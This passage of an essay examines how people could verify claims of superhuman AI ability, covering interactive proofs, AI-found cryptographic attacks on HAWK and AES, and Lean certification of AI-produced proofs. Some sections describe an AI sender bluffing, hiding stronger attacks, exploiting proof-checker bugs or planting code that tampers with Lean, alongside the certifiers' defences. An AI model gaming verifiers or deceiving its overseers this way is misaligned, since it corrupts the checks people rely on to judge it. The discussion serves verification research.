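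Chess requires a more elaborate version, because White can force a win only if White has a move that leaves a good answer to every reply Black could make, and so on to the end of the game. It also requires a limit on the number of moves. A computer can work out who wins by following one line of play to its end, noting the result, and reusing the same memory for the next line. It stores only the current line, so the memory it needs depends on how long a game can last.

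Theorists study this for chess on boards of any size, because they measure how the difficulty grows with the board. If games on larger boards can last exponentially many moves, a computer may not have enough memory to store even one line of play. Aaronson notes that generalised chess without a move limit is among the hardest problems in a class called EXP, which theorists believe is larger than PSPACE. With a reasonable limit, it falls within PSPACE and the theorem applies. The alien would therefore have to claim something like "White can force a win within 200 moves".

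The theorem also gives the sender unlimited computing power, which a real AI system would not have. The honest sender in the chess proof has to add up values over an astronomical number of cases, and a system might play perfect chess without being able to do that. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, begins a search for interactive proofs suited to AI safety, in which one AI system answers questions instead of two arguing against each other.

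The more basic limitation is that the audience needs a formula to check. Aaronson told AXRP that he was drawn to OpenAI partly by the hope of doing something similar with an AI as the sender and a human as the audience, but he never got beyond an analogy. The proof works because "White has a win" has an exact mathematical definition, and he knew of no such definition for an AI's loving humanity. "This system can disable an army" has the same problem, because nobody knows how to write it as a formula that the audience could test by choosing values for *x*.

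### Proving an ability rather than a fact

Even if the alien proved that White can force a win within 200 moves, it would have established only a fact about chess, and it might still play badly from most positions. A reader who commented on Aaronson's fable pointed out that an ingenious strategy might work from the opening position and require no godlike calculation once someone had thought of it. A person who had learned that strategy could temporarily pass as God.

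In *A visit from Alice and Bob*, a similar story by Yuen, two visitors answer a series of questions about polynomials, and the narrator concludes that they can solve every problem in PSPACE. Strictly, one series of questions would prove only that one answer is correct.

To test an ability, the audience needs fresh challenges. Another reader suggested that the bearded man could show his power by breaking SHA-1, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, by producing two different files with the same fingerprint. Aaronson replied that the crowd should choose a function the man did not know in advance, to rule out that he was merely a prophet who had once talked to God. The AI equivalent of a prophet is a sender who once had access to a stronger system and kept its answers. A fresh challenge exposes this sender, but not one who can still consult the stronger system, so the audience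 also has to cut the sender's outside connections.

A sender can prepare for only so many challenges. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. By looking up its replies, it would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that such a machine is logically possible but argues that, under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing the test shows a general capacity to converse. The machine's memory would have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

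The audience should therefore draw many challenges at random from a pool much too large for anyone to have prepared. A sender who can solve 90 per cent of the pool has about a 12 per cent chance of solving all of 20 random challenges, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of solving all of 50.

Such a test measures ability on the pool as a whole, and might miss a few problems that the sender cannot do. For some mathematical problems, an ability to solve most cases can be used to solve all of them. A theorem by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow implies this for the hardest problems in PSPACE, provided the cases are drawn at random in a certain way. Any particular case can be disguised as a batch of random ones, and its answer recovered from theirs. Power grids do not have this property. A system that could break into most randomly chosen grids might fail against the best-defended one, so an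 audience that cares about that grid has to test it specifically.

A time limit is sometimes necessary too. If the sender has a month to answer, it might pass the challenge to a large team of specialists. A time limit can rule this out if the audience knows roughly how long the best human teams would take with the best available computers. Without a limit, the audience would learn that the sender can get the problem solved, but not that an AI system solved it.

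### Proving possession of an advanced AI without revealing it

Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, designed a test that relies on a time limit. He imagined an inventor who has created a valuable AI system and wants credit for it, but fears that governments or competitors would seize it if they found it. The inventor needs to prove that the system exists without showing it to anyone.

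Yampolskiy models his "SuperCAPTCHA" on the CAPTCHA, the small puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. It uses tasks that he classes as *AI-complete*, meaning that only a person or a machine with human-level intelligence could do them. To rule out people, it sets more of these tasks than all of humanity could finish in the time allowed. If a test takes 50 billion hours of human work and someone returns it after one hour, seven billion people could not have done it, since each would have needed about seven hours. One of his examples is to describe 100 billion random images in two minutes. Human graders then check a random sample of the descriptions.

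Spot checks are a reasonable way to grade so much work. If 1 per cent of the descriptions were nonsense, a grader who looked at 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The argument against hidden human workers is also good, as long as the images are new.

But a system could pass the test without human help and still not be superintelligent. The test asks for human-quality work in enormous quantities, and Yampolskiy assumes that a sender can always produce more by running the same software on faster hardware. Passing would therefore establish at most human-level intelligence and a great many computers. If the task turns out to be easier than experts thought, passing would not establish even human-level intelligence. In 2012 it was reasonable to think that describing any image required general intelligence. Programs now do it routinely, including many that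 nobody would call superintelligent, so a sender with enough of them could pass.

The test would also be hard to run, because the audience would need 100 billion images that the sender had never seen. At 100 kilobytes each, these come to 10 petabytes, and delivering them within the two minutes would require a connection faster than 80 terabytes a second. Delivering them earlier would give the sender more time to work on them. Yampolskiy suggests that the inventor might let the AI system design the tests, but that would let the sender prepare answers in advance, which the audience is trying to prevent.

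The test also reveals more about the system than the title suggests. A *zero-knowledge* proof, in the technical sense, teaches the audience nothing except that the claim is true. In the graph test, an audience that follows the rules hears only the results of its own coin tosses. But Yampolskiy's inventor would hand over billions of examples of the system's work, which competitors could use to train an imitation. Yampolskiy mentions the labelled images as a benefit of the scheme, though the inventor would not share in that benefit.

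### Tests that depend on unbroken codes

The graph test and the chess proof have *unconditional* soundness. No amount of intelligence or computing power helps a liar, provided the audience's random choices stay secret until the right moment and its own computer works properly. Ordinary mathematical proofs share this advantage. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases a programme for controlling advanced AI on it, arguing that no system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. (The next section looks at proofs that a computer checks step by step.)

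Other tests are sound only if the sender cannot break a code. Suppose a sender has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and wants to convince experts without letting them steal the proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also found a method for this. The sender encrypts thousands of scrambled pieces of the proof and publishes them. The experts choose a few pieces for the sender to decrypt, then check that those pieces fit together. Both sides repeat this with fresh encryption until a sender with a faulty proof would almost certainly have failed.

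The encryption must stop the experts from reading the pieces they did not choose, and stop the sender from changing a piece after learning which ones they chose. Cryptographers can make either protection unconditional, but not both at once. If the second protection relies on a code being hard to break, a sender who can break it can make every chosen piece look right and so appear to prove anything. Aaronson lists proofs of this kind separately. Their validity depends on the sender's limited computing power and on an unproven conjecture that faking one would take too long. The very short proofs that some cryptocurrencies use are of this kind.

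This is a good basis for trust for most purposes, but it is less suitable for testing superhuman AI, because the sender may be better at breaking codes than anyone who has examined them. Two results that Anthropic published in July 2026 give some idea of how serious the problem is now.

The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let people confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, named HAWK as one of nine schemes to advance after 18 months of evaluation. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

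HAWK hides a simple grid of points in many dimensions behind a secret change of coordinates. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make the secret key easier to recover, but not that anyone could find one. The attack finds one, which roughly halves the number of dimensions the attacker has to search. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that this cuts the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For the larger HAWK-1024, the estimate falls from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives the same date.

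HAWK-512 is still far beyond practical attack. A machine that did a billion billion of these operations every second would need about ten million years. Straznickas and Weis recovered only two keys, both for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for codebreakers, and they did not attempt HAWK-512. The attack does not work on Falcon, another signature scheme built on grids of this general kind, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) also notes. No one was relying on HAWK, since it was only a candidate.

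An audience that had used HAWK-512 in June 2026 to sign the messages in a test would therefore have been safe from this attack, but both the audience and its expert advisers would have been badly wrong about the margin of safety. Straznickas and Weis quote a report in which NIST noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the kind of numbers HAWK uses. An estimate of a code's strength is based on the best attack that people know about, and a sender who has a better one and wants to be believed has good reason to keep it secret.

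The audience can reduce this risk by relying on the code only for a short time. If the sender has to decrypt its chosen pieces within a minute, an attack that takes several hours is too slow, unless the sender has done most of the work in advance. A sealed prediction that must stay unaltered for years, discussed in a later section, gives the sender much longer to attempt an attack.

The HAWK attack is easy to check. Anyone with a suitable server can generate a new key with the official HAWK software, run the published program, and see whether the key it recovers produces signatures that the official software accepts. Because the key is new, passing this test shows that the attack works, but it does not show who found the attack. Straznickas and Weis write that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work.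 That may well be accurate, but outsiders have to take it on trust, since a recovered key would look the same if a human expert had spent a year on the problem. The feat is also not clearly superhuman. In 2022 human researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, with a program that took about an hour on an ordinary computer, and Anthropic compares its model with top experts rather than placing it above them.

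Anthropic's second result is much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and its 128-bit version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack doesn't break full AES, and it is impractical even against seven rounds, because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing.

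So nobody can test the attack by running it. The evidence for how long it would take is a mathematical argument that somebody has to read. The model found the attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers who were not specialists in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic is much more confident in a later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, because its researchers can choose a random key and watch the program recover it within hours. An audience with three days to respond to a claim like the one about AES would have to decide before its experts had finished checking the argument.

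## AI proofs of 2026 accepted before anyone understood them

Anthropic's researchers spent nearly a month on the AES attack because they could check it only by following the argument. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians accepted two much longer arguments from AI systems before anyone had followed them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about fluids. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, and specialists certified it the next day. Both results came with a *formal proof*, which is written so that a computer program can check every step.

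### How a computer checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. After years of checking, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right. Hales wanted more certainty, and he and his colleagues spent about eleven years rewriting the proof so that a computer could check all of it.

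OpenAI and Alpöge both used Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove software correct, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. A Lean proof consists of a statement and a chain of steps leading to it, each of which must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. A mathematician or an AI system normally writes in a kind of shorthand, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A fairly small program called the *kernel* then checks these steps and rejects any that break a rule. The result doesn't depend on who or what produced the steps, or on how many failed attempts came first. Most projects also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that its maintainers review.

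The kernel checks only that the steps prove the statement. People still have to decide whether the statement means what its author claims and whether to trust the kernel.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

The terms after the equals sign represent friction within the fluid (ν is its viscosity), pressure *p*, and any outside force *f*, such as a spoon stirring a cup. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize for a solution.

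On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations break down. The agents ran on a model unavailable to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They took 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computation would have cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's prices for its best public model.

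Outsiders could not run the model, so the announcement alone was no better evidence than any other claim of strength. But OpenAI also published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected, meaning Lean found no errors in it. On that basis, he said, mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

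They said much less about why it was correct. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how one idea leads to the next. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that people had found it very difficult to understand anything from it. Both men commented only two weeks after the paper appeared, and Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

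NPR says a proof counts as complete if the code compiles. Lean users' own guidelines are stricter, for reasons the Riemann case makes clear. In December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cited a BBC report that researchers did not yet trust OpenAI's proof as much as the Riemann proof. Globes attributes the scepticism partly to claims that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged. Those claims affect who deserves the credit, but the proof could be correct even if they are true.

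### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, while Gauss's method estimates about 78,627. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers (numbers with two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map). The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that the first coordinate of each of those other points is exactly 1/2.

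On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper. Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) reports that only one file contained comments for human readers, and that a powerful rented server took 21 hours to compile all the files.

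The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Each check rules out a different way of passing off a bad proof as a good one.

**The statement is correct.** Anyone can write a complicated formula in Lean, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns against this. Alpöge's proof used a statement that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the first coordinate of *s* is 1/2.

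The exception for 1 shows why this takes expert attention. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been zero and the exception had been forgotten, the formal statement would have been false, and nobody could have proved it even if Riemann's own claim was true. A slip in the other direction, such as an exception that excluded too many points, could have made the statement easy to prove. But the audience had set this challenge, since the Mathlib statement was public more than a year before Alpöge's announcement and the people who wrote it were not trying to help him.

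**The code compiles.** A sender could fake this with a video of a successful compilation, or with files that work only on a machine it has prepared. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files on their own machines. They all got the same *export*, a single file listing every elementary step of the proof, which also showed that they were checking the same proof.

**The code proves that statement.** The Lean language lets users redefine almost anything, including whole numbers and addition. A sender could change the meaning of "zeta function" somewhere in 17 million lines, so that the last line looked exactly like the Riemann hypothesis but asserted something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and drew only on Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect its meaning. Two independent tools then confirmed that the file's statement matched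 the theorem he had proved. One of these tools was Comparator, which de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes as a judge for Lean proofs. It takes a file with gaps where the proofs should be and tests whether a submission fills them.

**The proof is valid.** Lean lets users skip a proof with the command `sorry` and add any axiom, even a false one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the five main theorems in the release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step had secretly assumed the Riemann hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

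In a result announced on 29 November, the company Axiom Math extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions, using three additional axioms that stand in for theorems in published papers. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code passed an independent check, but that somebody still had to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems. Writing about AI proofs in general, Jason Rute (2025), a contributor to the Lean users' forum, estimated that every such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

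### Malicious code and faulty checkers

The files in a Lean proof can contain programs that run while Lean compiles the proof. A malicious program could tamper with Lean so that it reported success whatever the kernel found. The certifiers therefore ran their final checks on the export, which is only a list of definitions and steps and contains nothing that runs. Malicious code might still have altered the export while Lean was producing it, but the checkers would accept the altered list only if it was a valid proof of the right statement.

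The kernel itself could have a bug. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, raised this possibility more than a year earlier, asking whether an AI system might exploit flaws in Lean instead of proving anything. The worry is reasonable, because a search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts will keep a false proof that exploits a bug as readily as a valid one. De Moura writes that AI systems trained by trial and error "will exploit every shortcut". Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK that 18 months of evaluation had missed, and a proof checker is also software with a specification that an AI system can study.

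The certifiers responded by using several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Jay mentions one in C#, one in Rust and one in Java. Sutherland's tests with other checkers also went well, although Head Topics reports that one, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on calculation steps in five of the 175,187 files. It accepted them after he raised the limit.

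A trick that works on one checker probably won't work on another, but programs written by different people can share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written by different people for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. And if Lean's rules of logic were inconsistent, a falsehood would follow from them, and every checker that applied the rules faithfully would accept it.

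Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, address this more fundamental problem. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The *trusted base* of a check is the people, machines and programs that it relies on and that nobody checks. Here it still includes the processors and compilers used to run the checkers, and the specialists who vouched for the statement. Understanding AI, a newsletter, wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This ignores possible errors in the statement and the hardware, but the conclusion seems about right. A fake proof would have had to pass the check on many machines,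 run by people who did not work for Anthropic and could all repeat the test.

Checking was fast because the statement, the comparison tools and the extra checkers existed before 20 November, and a group of people already knew how to use them. An audience that first had to write a formal definition of the feat would have needed much longer than a day.

Press reports can also misinform people about a certificate, and a minister who relied on them in this case would have understood it less well than a student who checked the proof on a rented server. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published after 23 November, said that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that the code stated the real problem, although the Lean and Mathlib communities had done so for the Riemann proof on 21 November. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's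 note had also mentioned 250,000 pages of proof, which he admitted three days later was a joke. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

### Certifying is not understanding

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof. He wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that condition. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release, arguing that Alpöge had in effect found the right book in a library of every possible book, and that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Hindustan Times reports both views and quotes Calegari's remark that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

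The disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and mathematicians wanted a proof mainly because they expected it to contain ideas they could use elsewhere. But an audience judging a display needs to know whether the sender really has a proof, and it can learn that without understanding any of the proof.

The receiver may still need to understand the proof to guess what the sender can do next. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, compares Alpöge and Claude's proof with the one OpenAI announced in October of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. When researchers took OpenAI's proof apart, they found many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Alpöge and Claude's proof seemed completely different to Keating at first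 glance. A certificate looks the same whether a system tirelessly combines known ideas or invents new ones, though the two kinds of system are dangerous in different ways.

People have come to understand the proof faster than the first reactions suggested. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8 per cent, and the shortened version never compiled. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two versions. One has about 300,000 lines and plenty of explanation for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and an ordinary computer can check it in an hour or two, Jay reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the compact version through several checkers, which found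 no errors.

Rubinstein has also explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. One central idea, as Root.cz summarises it, is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict. For example, the only non-negative whole number below 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 is zero. His exposition had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other groups have produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, with a lot of help from AI. At the start of December, no human had independently reviewed the whole argument, and nobody had found a serious error in it.

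The Clay Institute's procedure is slower. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so even a paper published in December 2026 could not qualify before December 2028. The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, the day after the certification. In December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This hesitation is weak evidence of doubt about the proof, since the institute also has to settle whether someone can win for work that an AI system largely did. Port's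 *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

### Who or what found the proofs

A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look the same if Alpöge had found it alone, so outsiders have to rely on his account of what Claude contributed. He says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Serious work began on 6 October and reached the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

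Alpöge gains no personal glory by giving Claude so much credit, which makes his account more believable. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the day after its shares began trading. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had first asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the flotation was imminent. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment, and says few people were better placed than Alpöge to solve the problem. The proof demonstrates what one exceptional mathematician and an unreleased model can do together. To find out what the model can do without him, testers would have to give it fresh open problems and exclude him from the work.

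It is also unclear how far the feat was beyond human ability. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claims to have proved the hypothesis without AI and had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier. Datta reports that Masullo calls the draft incomplete, and mathematicians are still working through it. If they can fill the gaps, at least one person was close to a proof without AI, though he took much longer than six weeks to write it down.

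OpenAI's case is more contentious. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge were already working together on Navier–Stokes, using several AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that this and a jump in its model's performance led it to try the model on all the open ones. It announced its proof a week later. Buckmaster says the company offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. He told NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that "they" had known more about the pair's work than they admitted, and added that "they" might mean the agents. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs.

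The Lean file cannot show whether the idea was copied, because a copied idea compiles as well as an original one. The best evidence would be OpenAI's records of what its agents could access, but OpenAI controls those records. Even if its denial is entirely true, the rumour was some help. A team that hears a problem has been solved has good reason to think it can find a solution too, and to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

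OpenAI also says its researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. Port describes the same people as coordinators who did not contribute as experts. Both descriptions could be accurate, but choosing which half-finished ideas to pass to another team takes some mathematical judgement, and outsiders cannot measure how much that judgement contributed to the success.

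OpenAI disclosed its unsuccessful attempts, which a bluffer would have hidden. It tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. By its own account, it used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the whole effort, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

### The theorem people wanted

A certificate applies to one exact statement, which may not be the one mathematicians hoped for. Alpöge's proof covers the original Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for the family of Dirichlet *L*-functions, but unwire.hk notes that it does not cover the conjectures about all the wider families.

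For Navier–Stokes the choice of statement matters more, because of the outside force *f*. Someone free to choose any force could easily produce a breakdown by writing down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, putting it into the equation, and defining *f* as whatever makes the two sides equal. Usually that force becomes infinite too. To rule this out, the Clay Institute's official description allows a force only if it remains smooth. Most mathematicians would rather know whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

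On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without a force. Understanding AI calls their result stronger than the one OpenAI published in September, which would make sense if OpenAI's breakdown needed a force. In that case, both results could satisfy the official description of the problem, but only the later one would answer the question when no force is applied.

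The later theorem was stronger, but it had been checked much less than the earlier one, which outsiders had tested. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in November that nobody outside the team had verified the later one. According to the files that accompanied the paper, the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends, so for a time outsiders could not test it.

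### From theorems to other kinds of power

Some people took the Riemann proof as a warning about AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a sign of danger. Bridson, quoted by Globes, compared mathematics to the canary in the coal mine and said nobody should now underestimate the raw intellectual ability of AI systems. Understanding AI, which reports Yudkowsky's view, considers it equally possible that AI's talent does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. On this view, a system could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

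Mathematics is an unusually favourable setting for an AI system because Lean checks every attempt quickly and reliably. The system can fail thousands of times with little consequence and show only the success. A military campaign allows few attempts, gives slow and misleading feedback, and involves an opponent who reacts.

If every system capable of winning a war could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and half of the weaker systems could too, a proof would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 as evidence of military strength. That is too low to make a deal possible in the earlier bargaining example. The figure of one half is invented. Someone who thinks mathematical and strategic ability almost always go together would choose a lower figure and get a higher ratio.

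The inference is stronger for tasks that resemble proving theorems. Someone trying to break into a computer, for example, also learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, and can often practise unnoticed on a copy of the target's software. After the Riemann proof, a government would have more reason to worry about its software and codes than about its tanks.

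## Judging feats that have no quick check

The proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof, but it cannot verify a battle plan, a cancer treatment or a campaign to change voters' minds, because whether these work depends on how enemies, bodies and voters behave. People judging a claim of superhuman skill at such tasks have to rely on weaker evidence, and if they are worse at the task than the system, they may not recognise a good performance.

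### Why expert grading stops working

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that AI systems may become superhuman at many tasks without anyone noticing. He imagines someone in 1970 who wants to test chess programs. The best program, Mac Hack VI, wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could grade each program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. A decade later the programs were better than all their graders, so the grades would have been meaningless.

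Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other. Under the usual rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. Suppose the best human has a rating of 2,800, one program 3,600 and another 4,000. The human should score about one point in 100 games against the weaker program and one in 1,000 against the stronger. After playing 20 games against each, the human would probably have lost all 40 and could not tell which program was better. If the programs play each other, the stronger one should take about 91 per cent of the points, so a short match would show which is better. Manheim says such matches are how we know that programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

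Medicine has no such contests. Suppose doctors find cancer on 100 of 1,000 scans, and an AI system marks those 100 plus 20 others. If the doctors' opinions are the answer key, the system has made 20 mistakes. If those 20 patients turn out to have tumours a year later, it made none, but somebody has to follow up with the patients to find out. Manheim thinks this follow-up is unlikely. He is more pessimistic about treatment, where doctors would reject an unfamiliar prescription and so never learn that it would have worked. Driverless cars are similarly hard to judge. He writes that they already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

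Manheim seems too pessimistic about treatment. A hospital could randomly assign willing patients to the system's treatment or the doctors'. If 10 per cent of the doctors' patients die and 8 per cent of the system's, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If only 1 per cent of the system's patients die, it would need about 100 in each group. A very large advantage is therefore easier to detect than a small one, as long as the best humans leave room for improvement. Getting permission may be harder, since an ethics committee would hesitate to approve a treatment that most doctors consider harmful.

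His argument also helps a bluffer. If experts cannot recognise a brilliant plan, a sender whose plan looks foolish to every general can reply that the generals are not clever enough to understand it. That might be true, but a sender with a foolish plan would give the same answer.

### Outcomes that anyone can observe

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a fake one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a version of this problem in which two supposed experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice could listen to their arguments, ask whether other experts agree, look at credentials, and consider what each expert stands to gain. Goldman thinks the experts' past results may be the best guide.

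Goldman argues that a novice can mark an expert's past answers and still need the expert, because the novice may be able to check a statement later that they couldn't check when it was made. Few people can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right, or repeatedly repairs broken machines, must have a method, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

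Goldman adds that such questions often have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. If two diseases each have only one cure among 10,000 medicines, a guesser who cannot hide failures has a 1 in 100 million chance of naming both cures.

Columbus's eclipse prediction would rightly have passed Goldman's test, because his almanac was based on real astronomy. But the test would not have shown whether Columbus had done the astronomy himself.

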